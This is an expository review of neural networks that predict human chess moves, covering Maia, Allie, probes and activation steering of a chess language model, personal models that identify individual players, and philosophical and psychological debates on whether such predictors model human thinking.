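The design of Siu and Istead's system, UniMaia, comes close to separating the two kinds of knowledge. They froze the weights of the recent Leela network and attached a second branch that uses a written description of the game, such as the players' ratings and the time control, to adjust Leela's internal signals. The branch adds exactly zero at the start of training, so the system initially plays like Leela. They then trained only the added parts to predict human moves.

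Adding parts trained on human moves to a frozen Leela network raised its accuracy on Allie's benchmark from 41.3% to 55.5%. The added parts saw about 67 million moves, less than 1% of the number that Maia-2 trained on. This suggests that a model that already knows chess needs fairly little extra training to learn how people play. The move count understates the training involved, though, because the added branch reads its descriptions with a 3-billion-parameter language model that had already trained on chess material. Siu and Istead also suspect that keeping the Leela network frozen, which separates knowledge of chess from knowledge of people, lowers accuracy.

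When the description specifies a rating far below those in the training data, the system's predicted moves partly drift back toward stronger play. Siu and Istead attribute this to the frozen network, the underlying engine whose own play begins to show where the human data runs out.

### Counting in bits

Accuracy depends only on a predictor's top choice, so two networks with the same favourite move get the same score even if one gives it a probability of 35% and the other 95%. The training penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the move actually played, takes these differences into account. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is measured in bits and is often called surprise. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit.

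Suppose the position in the opening trap has 35 legal moves, and 60% of players take the queen while 40% take the knight. A guesser who knows only the rules gives each move a probability of 1/35, so its log loss is 5.13 bits whichever move is played. An engine that finds the mate might give the knight capture 90% and the queen capture 1%. A predictor that had learned the true proportions would give the knight capture 40% and the queen capture 60%. The move count and percentages are invented, but the losses can be calculated from them.

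| Guess | Cost if the player takes the queen | Cost if the player takes the knight | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 5.13 bits | 5.13 bits | 5.13 bits |
| Strong engine | 6.64 bits | 0.15 bits | 4.05 bits |
| Trained on people | 0.74 bits | 1.32 bits | 0.97 bits |

When the player falls for the trap, the engine's prediction is worse than a random guess among the legal moves, because it gives the player's move almost no probability. The human-trained predictor is more than three bits better on average. Typical positions are very different. If a player has just lost a piece and can simply recapture, the engine and the predictor may both give the recapture a 95% probability, and human data adds nothing.

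Tang and colleagues reported the average over real games as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprise in bits. It is the number of equally likely moves that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. Maia-2's perplexity is 4.07, and the best of the three earlier Maia networks they tested scored 4.67. They give these figures in "bits", which must be a slip, because a crude guesser that put 53% on Maia-2's top choice and spread the rest evenly over the other 34 moves would average about 3.4 bits, and Maia-2 can hardly be worse than that. As perplexities, the figures correspond to 2.03 and 2.22 bits. Monroe and colleagues report an average penalty of 1.387 for the small Maia-3. If that is in natural logarithms, as is usual, it equals 2.0 bits, which agrees well with Maia-2's 2.03 even though the two results come from different positions.

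With 35 legal moves, a human-trained predictor reduces the average surprise from about 5.1 bits to about 2.0. Nobody seems to have published how much of that drop an engine could achieve, but we can estimate a rough range. If an engine's top choice is right 46% of the time and the guesser spreads the other 54% evenly, the average surprise is 3.7 bits. That guess ignores most of the engine's information, since players are far more likely to choose its second or third choice than a random blunder. If its next four choices were right 10% of the time each, and the remaining 30 moves shared 14%, the average would be 2.9 bits. On these two estimates, human data would account for between 0.9 and 1.7 bits of the 3.1-bit drop, or roughly a third to a half.

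This is much more than the eighth that came from subtracting accuracies. The figures differ because a lot of what a network learns from people is how tempting they find moves other than the one it ranks first. The calculation is also a rough version of the measurement Donald Hobson suggested to Garrabrant, with a self-play engine standing in for the background facts.

The estimate is rough because it combines accuracies and perplexities from different test sets, and because the engine's probabilities beyond its top choice are guesses. A raw engine would do much worse than either figure, because it gives almost no probability to moves it rates as bad and is penalized heavily when people play them. To get sensible predictions from it, someone has to use human games to spread its probabilities more evenly, so even the baseline contains a little information about people.

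Siu and Istead offer a partial check. They report the average probability that each network gave to the move the person played, which was 0.31 for Leela and 0.44 for Allie on the blitz benchmark. This confirms that the networks' probabilities differ, but the measure can mislead because, unlike surprise, it doesn't penalize overconfidence. A predictor can raise its average by putting all its probability on the move it rates most likely, even when its best estimate is that people would split between several moves.

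The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. Among the older Maia networks, the 1100 network has the highest top-choice accuracy on players rated up to 1600 (51.5%, against 48.5% for the 1900 network). The 1900 network has the better (lower) perplexity on the same group, 4.44 against 5.05, although Tang and colleagues measured this on a different set of positions. So the result that each network best predicts players at its own level may hold for the network's top choice but not for the probabilities it assigns to moves.

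### Why accuracy may have a ceiling

Between 2020 and 2026 the best accuracy on the shared test set rose from 51.6% to 57.1%, and the last step, from Allie to Maia-3, was 1.2 points. As the trap's 60–40 split illustrates, no predictor can reach all of the remaining 43%. With *q* again standing for the share of players who choose each move, the best possible accuracy is the average, over positions, of the largest share:

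$$\text{best accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a q_a\right]$$

Monroe and colleagues think their network is already close to the limit for weak and average players, where accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. They argue that these players are easy to model but inconsistent, so a better network would improve little on them. Strong players are more consistent but harder to model, because predicting their moves requires following more sophisticated chess. The figures in *Matilda* fit this account. Going from the 23-million-parameter Maia-3 to the 79-million-parameter version adds 0.2 points for players rated 900 to 1200 and 2.4 points for players rated 2500 to 2800. A good part of the recent gains for strong players may therefore come from networks being better at chess, rather than from progress in modelling people.

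By contrast, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the supply of human games was the main limit on Allie, because doubling its size barely helped. Maia-3 later predicted human moves more accurately than Allie with less than a quarter of the parameters, so Allie hadn't reached the ceiling on accuracy. Researchers can't simply measure that ceiling, because they would need many people to face the same position, and the positions that recur often are nearly all from openings and endgames.

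The ceiling on accuracy also depends on what information the predictor is given. A player's rating, the earlier moves of the game and the time on the clock each narrow down who is playing and in what circumstances, and choices that look random across a population may be quite regular for one person. So we can't infer how predictable any particular player is from an accuracy near the limit for "a player rated 1500".

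Accuracy may be a poor measure of how much a move predictor knows about people. When Sogliuzzo and colleagues trained Maia-2 further on the games of individual players, its mean accuracy rose by only 0.5%, which they took as a sign that accuracy is limited as a measure of style. The trap shows how this could happen. If one player takes the queen 90% of the time and the rating group does so 60% of the time, a predictor that learns this about the player still predicts the same move with the same accuracy, but its average surprise falls from 0.80 bits to 0.47. The difference between 60% and 90% matters a great deal to an opponent deciding whether to set the trap.

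## What the networks represent about a player's skill and identity

If a predictor expects one player to take the queen 90% of the time, and other players of the same rating to take it 60% of the time, something inside it has to differ between them. For skill, the Maia networks have this difference by design. Maia-2 receives the players' ratings and looks up one of 11 embeddings, short lists of learned numbers that each stand for a rating band. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) explains how the network uses the embedding. The network turns the board into many channels, each of which responds to some learned pattern. It then applies attention, which sets how much each channel draws on the others, and mixes the skill embedding into that operation at every stage. This "skill-aware attention" lets the network predict different moves for the same board at 1100 and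 1900. It doesn't show whether a network would form an estimate of skill on its own, because the designers gave this one the rating.

### A network that estimates skill from the moves alone

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained language models on 16 million Lichess games written as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models learned only to predict the next character and received no rules, board or ratings. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. Training had also produced an internal record of the board. Linear probes trained on the model's activations identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network of the same design.

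A network like this also has a reason to estimate how good the players are. Let *h* be the moves so far, *b* the current board and *r* the player's skill. The best available prediction for a move *a* is

$$p(a\mid h)=\sum_r p(r\mid h)\,p(a\mid b,r)$$

so a better estimate of *r* makes for a better prediction. Suppose a player is equally likely to be weak or strong, and in some position 60% of weak players and 10% of strong ones leave a piece undefended. If this player does so, the chance that they are weak rises from 50% to 86%. If 30% of weak players and 80% of strong ones would find the best move later on, a good predictor should now lower its probability for that move from 55% to 37%. (The numbers are invented.)

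Karvonen looked for such an estimate with another probe, which he first trained to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points. This is a modest result, because most of the games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900, and a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215. He therefore switched to an easier task, classifying players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69.3% on the untrained one.

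The untrained network is the control. Its random weights still pass on some of the text, which is evidently enough for a classifier to tell many weak games from strong ones. Only the trained network's 21-point advantage over the control is evidence that training taught it something about skill. Karvonen couldn't explain why probes on the untrained network became more accurate in deeper layers.

#### Why he changed the activations

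A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract information from the network's activations, but not that the network uses that information. An estimate of skill could be a by-product of something else, such as a count of undefended pieces, and have no effect on the predicted move. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

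Karvonen first altered the network's internal record of the board. He subtracted the vector that his probe associated with a particular piece, such as a pawn on c2, and left the text of the game unchanged. If the network relies on that record, it should then choose moves that would be legal with the pawn gone. The change raised the share of its moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92%. Without it, the network usually tried to move the missing piece.

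For skill, he took the difference between the network's average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added this vector to the network's activations, or subtracted it, while the network played 5,000 games against the weakest Stockfish. He repeated the test from boards reached by 20 random moves. The figures below are scores in percent, with a draw counting as half a win.

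| Network and starting point | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The drop in the last column is weaker evidence than the improvement, because almost any interference can make a network play worse, while accidental improvement is much less likely. Karvonen did check that more than 98% of the network's moves remained legal. After 20 random moves, adding the vector multiplied the larger network's score by 2.6, so the network had been capable of better moves than it was playing. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like the work of very weak players, and the network continues the game as such players would. His skill probe supports this, since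 it classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill.

The same result raises a doubt about what the vector represents. Nobody played those random moves, so the network's estimate cannot have been an estimate of a person. It may be closer to a summary of how good the moves have been so far, which is usually a fair guide to the player. But a chess coach shown the same moves would also conclude that the players were beginners, and would be applying a real concept of skill to people who didn't exist. The experiment shows that the network has an adjustable quantity that behaves like skill and affects its moves, but not whether that quantity represents the quality of the moves or the skill of a player.

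Probes of the larger network recovered the board most accurately around layer 12 of 16, and the player's skill most accurately in the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and some possible moves while it separately estimates skill, and that the estimate then influences which move it picks. This fits Jiao and colleagues' finding that Maia-2 keeps its information about threats even when the rating input makes it predict a blunder. In both networks, skill seems to affect the choice of move more than it affects what the network represents about the position.

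### What earlier moves add

In theory, the best move doesn't depend on how the position arose, apart from a few details such as whether a player may still castle. If earlier moves improve the prediction of human play, they probably carry information about the players. The first Maia paper, by McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, lists the history of the game among the changes made to improve prediction, although the Maia-3 paper classes the original Maia as a network without history.

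Monroe and colleagues trained versions of the small Maia-3 that differed only in how many earlier positions they received. The network matched 54.0% of players' moves with no earlier positions, 55.4% with the previous seven, and 55.4% with the previous 31. The gain from earlier positions was largest for weak players and shrank steadily as ratings rose, whereas the gain from a bigger network grew with rating.

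They suggest that people form plans, reveal weaknesses and make choices that their earlier actions help to predict. The gain levels off at seven positions, which cover only three or four moves by each side. These recent moves more likely show what the player is in the middle of doing, or reacting to, than build a profile of the player, since a profile should keep improving with a longer record. Part of the gain may have nothing to do with people, because Maia-3's input lists only where the pieces stand, and the earlier positions restore some missing facts about castling and en passant captures. But those facts matter to strong players too, so they don't easily explain why weak players benefit most.

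Maia-3 also receives both ratings, so history adds little information about skill. Karvonen's network receives no ratings, so any information it has about the players must come from the moves.

### Personal models

The obvious way to represent one person is to train a network on that person's games. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) continued training an existing Maia network separately for each of 400 Lichess players, who were rated between 1000 and 2000 and had at least 20,000 games each. They had expected this to fail because they doubted that individuals differ enough for a personal model to do much better than a model of everyone at that level.

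The personal models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best general Maia for each player, but the gain depended heavily on the amount of data. With 1,000 games, the personal model was less accurate than the nearest general one (49.7% against 52.7%), probably because it memorized the small sample. It was more accurate with 5,000 games (55.0% against 53.2%) and with 40,000 (58.0% against 52.8%). The choice of which Maia to start training from made little difference, even when its rating band was far from the player's own.

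#### Identifying a player

In 2021 the group had built a network solely to identify players by their moves. Personal models can do this without extra training. To find out who played a set of games, the group ran all 400 models on them and chose the one that predicted the most moves correctly. The table gives the share of players identified on the first guess, where chance would give 0.25%. A "single move" is one move by one side.

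| Games available | All moves | Without the first 10 single moves | Without the first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

A classifier that used only how many centipawns each move lost never got above 1.4% accuracy. So people can be identified by which moves they choose, but hardly at all by how good those moves are. The models did slightly better when the team kept only the blunders (98.9% against 98.3% with 100 games). The team defined blunders broadly, counting about 35% of all moves, but this still left the models far fewer moves to work with. Mistakes seem to carry more information about who made them than good moves do, which makes sense because players who find the best move all play the same one.

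It is easy to read too much into the 98%. A hundred games contain about 4,000 moves by one player. If the right model predicts 55% of them and a wrong model 50%, the right one is ahead by about 200 correct predictions, while luck typically moves a model's total by about 30. A small advantage per move becomes overwhelming when it accumulates. With 10 games the lead is only 20 and luck is worth about 10, so some of the 399 wrong models will get ahead by chance. McIlroy-Young and colleagues make the argument precise. If the right model's accuracy is (1 + ε) times that of the others, and there are *n* players, then

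$$m>\frac{24}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\ln n+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

moves are enough to pick the right player with probability of at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1, *n* = 400 and δ = 0.1 this gives roughly 20,000 moves, or 500 games, so the guarantee is cautious compared with what they found in practice. Near-perfect identification is thus compatible with models that know only a little more about each person than about the average player.

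### From 5,000 games to 20

Playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it. Tang and colleagues wanted personal models for the rest, and their system, Maia4All, needs about 20 games. It works in two stages:

- They replace Maia-2's 11 embeddings for rating bands with separate embeddings for a large set of very active players, the prototypes, drawn equally from every band. They train these embeddings together with the rest of the network, which makes the network more responsive to differences between individuals.
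- For a new player, they freeze the network and train only one new embedding. It starts as a weighted average of the prototypes whose moves look most like the new player's, which a separate matching network picks out.

With 20 games from each new player, accuracy rose from 51.5% for ordinary Maia-2 to 53.2%. Skipping the first stage and training an embedding directly on the new player's games raised accuracy to only 51.9%. The network apparently has to learn from many other people how players can differ before a few games from one person help much.

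The matching network also identifies players. Given about 20 games, it picked the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time, even though the data leave out the first ten single moves of each game. This beats the earlier personal models' result on 30 games and 400 candidates, but the matching network was choosing among prototypes it had been specifically trained to recognize.

Tang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of new players in two dimensions. The points lay roughly along a line from weak to strong players, with some scatter that Tang and colleagues interpreted as style. If they are right, such an embedding mostly represents a player's strength. But the plot is only loose evidence, because reducing the embeddings to two dimensions could have hidden other differences between players.

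### Grandmasters are harder to tell apart

McIlroy-Young and colleagues found much smaller gains from personal models for grandmasters, players who hold the highest title in chess. Very strong players often choose the same near-optimal moves, so a personal model has less to add. Two 2026 studies worked on this problem.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues gave each of 16 champions of the 20th century a new embedding in Maia-2 and trained nothing else. This barely changed accuracy, so they built a measure of style. It reduces the boards before and after each move to a point on a plane, divides the plane into a grid, and compares how often two sets of moves land in each cell, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1. The measure can tell champions apart, since a champion's training and test games were never more than 0.069 apart, while any two champions were at least 0.101 apart. But champions from similar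 eras were closer to each other, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that some of the differences may come from the opening theory of the time.

Their imitations were less convincing. The version that scored best on style added a short search to the network. Its average distance from the champion it was supposed to copy was 0.101, the same as the distance between the two most similar champions, and it matched only 26% of the champions' moves. They acknowledge that the search may have improved the style score only by smoothing the distribution of moves, which would bring it closer to any player's.

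In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) made ten copies of Karvonen's larger network and trained each one further on the games of a different modern grandmaster. On games kept out of training, a player's own copy predicted 48.3% of his moves on average, compared with 46.6% for the other nine copies. For nine of the ten copies, the player whose moves received the highest probabilities was the one the copy was trained on. Pairs of copies also differed more in their internal activations on games by either of their two players than on games by others, so the training had changed more than the final output.

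The advantage of a player's own copy was largest in the opening but continued into the endgame. Frisoni and colleagues correctly conclude that the copies can't merely have memorized opening sequences, but openings also influence the rest of the game. Someone who always plays the same defense reaches the same kinds of middlegame, and a copy may have learned how to handle those pawn structures without learning anything else about the player.

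### Simulating games between players who meet only in the test

*Amadeus*, a September 2026 preprint by Karl Hanna of Queen's University Belfast, sets personal models the harder task of predicting what happens when two people play each other, after learning each person separately. Hanna chose eight elite grandmasters, among them Magnus Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana. He withheld all 1,609 recorded games between them, which cover 28 pairs with 25 to 131 games each. Each player's model learned only from games against opponents outside the group.

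He trained the base network from scratch using Maia-3's design, since the published Maia-3 might already have been trained on these players' games. He excluded their known Lichess accounts from the training data, and when he later added professional games, he left out every game by any of the eight. He then personalized the frozen network in two ways.

The simpler way was to give each player a vector of 128 numbers in place of the usual embedding for his rating. Hanna's other method takes the five moves that the base network considers most likely and re-ranks them. Another small network describes each candidate move *m* as a list of 32 numbers φ(*m*), and every player has a style vector *u* of the same length. The method adds to the move's score

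$$\sigma\sqrt{32}\,\cos(\varphi(m),u)$$

where σ is a learned scale. Moves that point in the same direction as the player's style therefore go up the ranking.

For all eight players and both methods, a player's own vector predicted his moves in held-out games against outsiders better than any of the other seven vectors did. The differences were tiny. Replacing the rating embedding with the player's own vector reduced average surprise by about 0.01 bits per move, if Hanna used natural logarithms, as is usual.

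Hanna then had the models play each other, 10,000 games for each pair, and repeated this with one or both players replaced by a generic elite player. He compared the simulated games with the withheld real ones on two points, the share of wins, draws and losses and the share of each opening family, such as the Sicilian Defense. For both he used the total variation distance,

$$TV(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

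which is the fraction of simulated games that would have to change category for the shares to match.

The result in the preprint's abstract comes from a test of identity, in which Hanna assigned the eight learned players to the eight names in all 8! = 40,320 possible orders and calculated the average distance for each. If personalization only made the models play more like elite grandmasters in general, the correct order would do no better than the others.

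| | Player vector | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Results: distance with generic players | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| Results: distance with both players personalized | 0.150 | 0.163 |
| Results: rank of the correct order | 143rd | 8,096th |
| Openings: distance with generic players | 0.554 | 0.555 |
| Openings: distance with both players personalized | 0.537 | 0.437 |
| Openings: rank of the correct order | 1,789th | 1st |

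For openings under re-ranking, the correct identities gave the closest match of all 40,320 possible assignments. The average assignment had a distance of 0.580, which is worse than using generic players, so the style vectors contain something specific to each player. An opening depends on both players' choices, and these players had never met in the training data, so their opening preferences carried over to new opponents.

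The simulations did not reproduce most of the interaction. Re-ranking did not bring the simulated game results closer to the real ones, and the player vectors did so only slightly. Even in the best match on openings, 44% of the simulated games would have to change opening family to match the real distribution. Part of that gap is due to small samples, because a few dozen real games spread over many openings would differ even from a perfect model's simulation. Hanna estimated this effect at 38% for generic players and 32% for the re-ranked ones. Subtracting these figures is crude, but it suggests that about half of the improvement on openings comes from the personalized distributions being easier to match with few games. He cannot say whether the remaining gap is due to imperfect models of the players or to something particular to each pair.

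The results also call for caution because Hanna added the test of identities after seeing the main results, and the work has a single author and covers eight players of one type. His models never resign or agree to a draw, which real grandmasters often do. A Stockfish check before every move lowered the probability of poor moves, and Hanna reports that this reduced the differences between players. A combination of the two methods did nearly as well as the better one on each measure, but he devised it after the fact too. He also didn't compare his models with a plain table of how often each player chooses each opening, which might predict openings just as well.

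### Habits, openings or the person

Much of what these models learn about individuals is their opening repertoire. In McIlroy-Young and colleagues' study, personal training reduced the models' average uncertainty about a move from 2.40 to 0.92 in the opening, but only from 2.15 to 1.95 afterwards. (They call these figures perplexities, but a perplexity can't be below 1, so they are probably in bits.) A repertoire is a superficial fact about a person, since players choose their openings in advance and can look up each other's in a database.

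Openings don't fully explain this, though. When the team ignored the first 30 single moves, they could still identify 55% of players from 100 games, more than 200 times the rate of guessing. By that stage only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the training data, so the models could not have been repeating remembered moves. The results were much the same on games from December 2020, the month after the training data ended, so the habits lasted at least that long. Opening choices could still account for some of this, since they affect which positions come later. A cleaner test would show many players the same unfamiliar positions, perhaps as puzzles, and check whether the personal models predict which player chooses which move.

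Researchers have applied these methods outside chess, but whether the traits themselves extend beyond chess is a separate question. Tang and colleagues used the same two stages to adapt a language model to individual authors, starting from 100 writers with a lot of text on Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. Hanna cites work by Omi and colleagues that learned short style vectors for people in chess and the video game Rocket League. Hanna also cites a study by Park and colleagues that built language-model agents of 1,052 people from interviews and surveys. On held-out survey questions, the agents matched the participants' answers 86% as consistently as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

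This is evidence that people are predictable in many domains, given data from each one. It doesn't show that a vector learned from someone's chess predicts how they write, vote or respond to pressure. The chess studies described here tested their player models only on chess. A habit of attacking too early might come from general impatience or from a book about attacking chess that the player read as a teenager, and we can't tell which from the moves alone.

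### Imitating a particular person

Some of the ethical questions don't depend on the answer. McIlroy-Young and colleagues raise three, although they consider chess a relatively low-risk place to study them. Identifying people by their behavior can expose those who want to stay anonymous, which they note has disproportionately harmed marginalized groups. A model that plays like a particular person could help a cheater get past systems that look for engine moves, and an opponent could practice against it to prepare to beat that person.

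Their other concern is what they call mimetic models, systems that imitate a specific individual, which they discuss at length in a companion paper. Their examples extend far outside chess. Someone could rehearse an encounter with a person they have never met, an employer could replace a person's work with that of a model based on them, and people could use models of themselves to get more done. Hanna's simulations go further than these examples by staging an encounter between two people who are both absent.

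McIlroy-Young and colleagues removed usernames and other identifying details to protect the players in their study. That offers limited protection when the games are public. Anyone with one of the personal models could run it on the games of known accounts and look for the account whose moves it predicts unusually well.

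## Whether a move predictor is a model of human thinking

A network can pick one player out of 400 without containing anything that resembles what the player thinks about at the board. Whether a move predictor models thinking, as the cognitive view holds, depends on what a model of thinking has to get right. People who argue about this rely on four different tests, which the opening trap can illustrate:

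- Outputs: the model chooses the moves that people choose, in the same proportions. If 60% of players take the queen, it gives that move a probability of 60%.
- Errors: the model goes wrong where people do, and with the same moves. A program that plays a random bad move 60% of the time fails this test, even if it loses as often as people do.
- Changed tasks: the model's predictions stay right in situations unlike its training data. If somebody warned the players that the position contained a trap, fewer would take the queen, and a model of their thinking should predict the drop.
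- Internal steps: the model reaches its move the way people do, perhaps by noticing the undefended queen, checking one reply and missing the bishop check.

### A table that plays like a person

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior as well as on the behavior itself, so outputs alone can never settle whether a system is intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, all written in advance by programmers. Whenever a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

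A chess version of Block's machine would be a table listing, for every position and rating, the share of players who choose each move. No network could beat it on the output test, and it would also pass the error test because the shares include blunders. But it would look up each move in the table, which isn't how anyone chooses a move. If Block is right, even very high move-matching accuracy doesn't show that Maia models thinking.

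Nobody could build the full table, since most positions occur only once. Block could set this sort of objection aside because he was asking what intelligence is, and an imaginary machine is enough for that, but the objection matters for an actual predictor. Each of the original Maia networks has about 10 million parameters and trained on 12 million games, or roughly 800 million moves. With around 80 moves for every parameter, a network can't have stored them one at a time, so it must have found regularities that hold across positions. Those regularities might still be shallow. For example, "players rated 1100 usually take an undefended queen" is a regularity that leaves out everything that goes through a player's mind.

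### Treating a chess program as a thinker

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, came to almost the opposite conclusion and used chess computers to explain it, beginning with *Intentional Systems* (1971). Someone could try to predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the currents in its circuits or studying its program, but neither is practical when the program is strong. It works much better to assume that the computer knows the position, wants to win, and will do what makes sense given both. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if the stance predicts a system reliably and in many situations, the system really does have beliefs and goals, because having them consists in nothing more than being predictable in this way. They need not appear in the code. Dennett reported a designer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early", and the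 complaint was accurate and useful although the program contained no such instruction.

On this account Maia has something like beliefs. If you assume that Maia, set to 1100, wants to win and misses what players rated 1100 miss, you will predict its moves fairly well, and you can reasonably say it "thinks" it is winning a queen when it falls for the trap. These beliefs are minimal, and Dennett allowed that even a thermostat has a few. Maia's belief about the queen affects only its next move, while a person's also affects what they say after the game, how annoyed they are and whether they fall for the trap next time.

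The intentional stance is also a way of predicting people, as when Leela is used to guess their moves. Dennett accepted that the stance breaks down when a system falls short of rationality, and that predicting the system then takes some knowledge of how it works and where it fails. Maia gets part of that knowledge from human games, which show where people fail but not the mental processes that make them fail there.

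### Mistakes that no single player makes

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how prediction accuracy varied with the size of the player's mistake. Maia and Leela, which was trained without human data, both predicted good moves better than bad ones, but almost every Maia network beat every Leela network across the whole range. Maia therefore predicts human errors better than Leela does, but is still least accurate on the largest mistakes.

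A network trained on a population can also have a pattern of errors that no individual player has. Suppose ten players each blunder once in ten moves, all in different positions. In every position nine of the ten find a sound move, so a predictor that always plays its top choice never blunders and beats all of them. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, report that this seems to happen with the weakest Maia networks, which outplay the people they imitate when the networks always play their likeliest move. The strongest Maia network, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, plays worse than those players, except in very fast games.

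Zhang and colleagues saw a similar weakness in Allie. Without search, it blundered pieces in ways that strong players don't. Some players who faced it in their online study enjoyed its human-like mistakes, but others complained about blunders late in the game. (All of them knew that they were playing a program, which may have affected their judgement.)

### What tree search adds

The original Maia chooses a move in a single pass through the network. Adding a tree search with ten rollouts, each of which explores one line of play, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further rollouts made no difference. This may seem to suggest that players on Lichess mostly choose by intuition, and that a program becomes less like them when it calculates.

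Jacob and colleagues showed that the result depends on how closely the search stays to human choices. They used the same Maia networks with 50 rollouts per move. At each step, the search tries the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

where *Q* is the search's current estimate of how well the move turns out, τ is the probability that Maia gives it, and *N* counts how often the search has tried it. The constant *c* sets the balance. When it is large, the search stays close to Maia's own probabilities, and when it is small, the search goes wherever it expects to win. The table shows accuracy in percent, with each network predicting players from its own rating band.

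| Players predicted | Maia alone | Search, *c* = 5 | Search, *c* = 2 | Search, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |

A search that stays close to human habits improves prediction at every level, by 0.2 points for players rated 1100 and 1.1 for players rated 1900. A search that strays from them makes prediction worse, especially for weak players. The Maia team may have used a setting that strayed too far. Jacob and colleagues found that the best value of *c* falls as players get stronger, which fits the idea that strong players plan more deeply and care more about small differences between moves. They also found signs that search helps more in slower games.

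Allie's network predicts how long a person would think about a move, and the program searches more when the predicted time is longer. This adaptive search raised move-prediction accuracy by only 0.2 points, with the gain coming at ratings of 2300 and above, and a search of fixed size did equally well. Search had a much larger effect on playing strength, which isn't surprising, because one missed tactic can lose a game but counts as a single wrong prediction among dozens. Against opponents rated around 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search, 2318 with the fixed search and 2528 with the adaptive one.

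These results are weak evidence about how people choose moves. They suggest that looking ahead influences human choices, more so for strong players. But a predictor can get most of the benefit without searching, because the games it learns from already contain the results of people's calculations. Maia-3, which doesn't search, is more accurate than Allie with search. Some looking ahead may also happen within a network's layers during a single pass. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that found signs of learned planning inside one of Leela's networks. So Maia's lack of a search program doesn't show that people, or Maia itself, play without calculating.

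Allie also predicts how long people think before moving. Its predicted times correlate with their actual times at *r* = 0.697, which accounts for about half of the variation. But Allie learned this from recorded clock times, through a separate output. The network itself does the same amount of computation for every move, so a longer predicted time doesn't come from more computation. Players also noticed that Allie sometimes paused for a long time when there was only one reasonable move.

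### Models that spell out the steps

Psychologists studied how chess players think long before anyone trained networks on their games. In work from the 1940s, published in English as *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1965), Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters did not look much further ahead than strong amateurs, but they concentrated on good moves almost immediately. They could also rebuild a position from a real game far more accurately than weaker players after seeing it for a few seconds. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon found that this advantage nearly vanished when the pieces stood on random squares. They proposed that masters recognize thousands of familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, which bring plausible moves to mind.

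If Chase and Simon are right, much of expert play is recognition, and Maia's single pass from board to likely moves resembles recognition more than an engine's search does. This is a point in favor of the cognitive view. But the theory of chunks also predicts how many pieces a player will remember and how scrambling the board affects recall. Maia doesn't predict either, so it can't be tested on them.

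Bas van Opheusden and colleagues built a model with explicit steps in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). They considered chess too complex for good estimates of how far ahead people plan, so they used a version of four-in-a-row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. This game still has about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> positions in which play continues, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. The model scores a position by simple features such as three pieces in a line, explores the most promising continuations first, drops those that look bad, and sometimes overlooks a feature. Fitting it to a person's moves gives an estimate of how far ahead the person plans, and this planning depth grew with expertise. The team also checked the model against response times and eye movements, which they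 had not used to fit it.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a close copy of this model to represent an expert. With settings estimated from experienced players, the model expands its search 636 times per move, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. The paper proposes that people facing an unfamiliar game instead simulate it quickly and shallowly. If a theory stated in these terms is wrong about how people think, experiments can show it.

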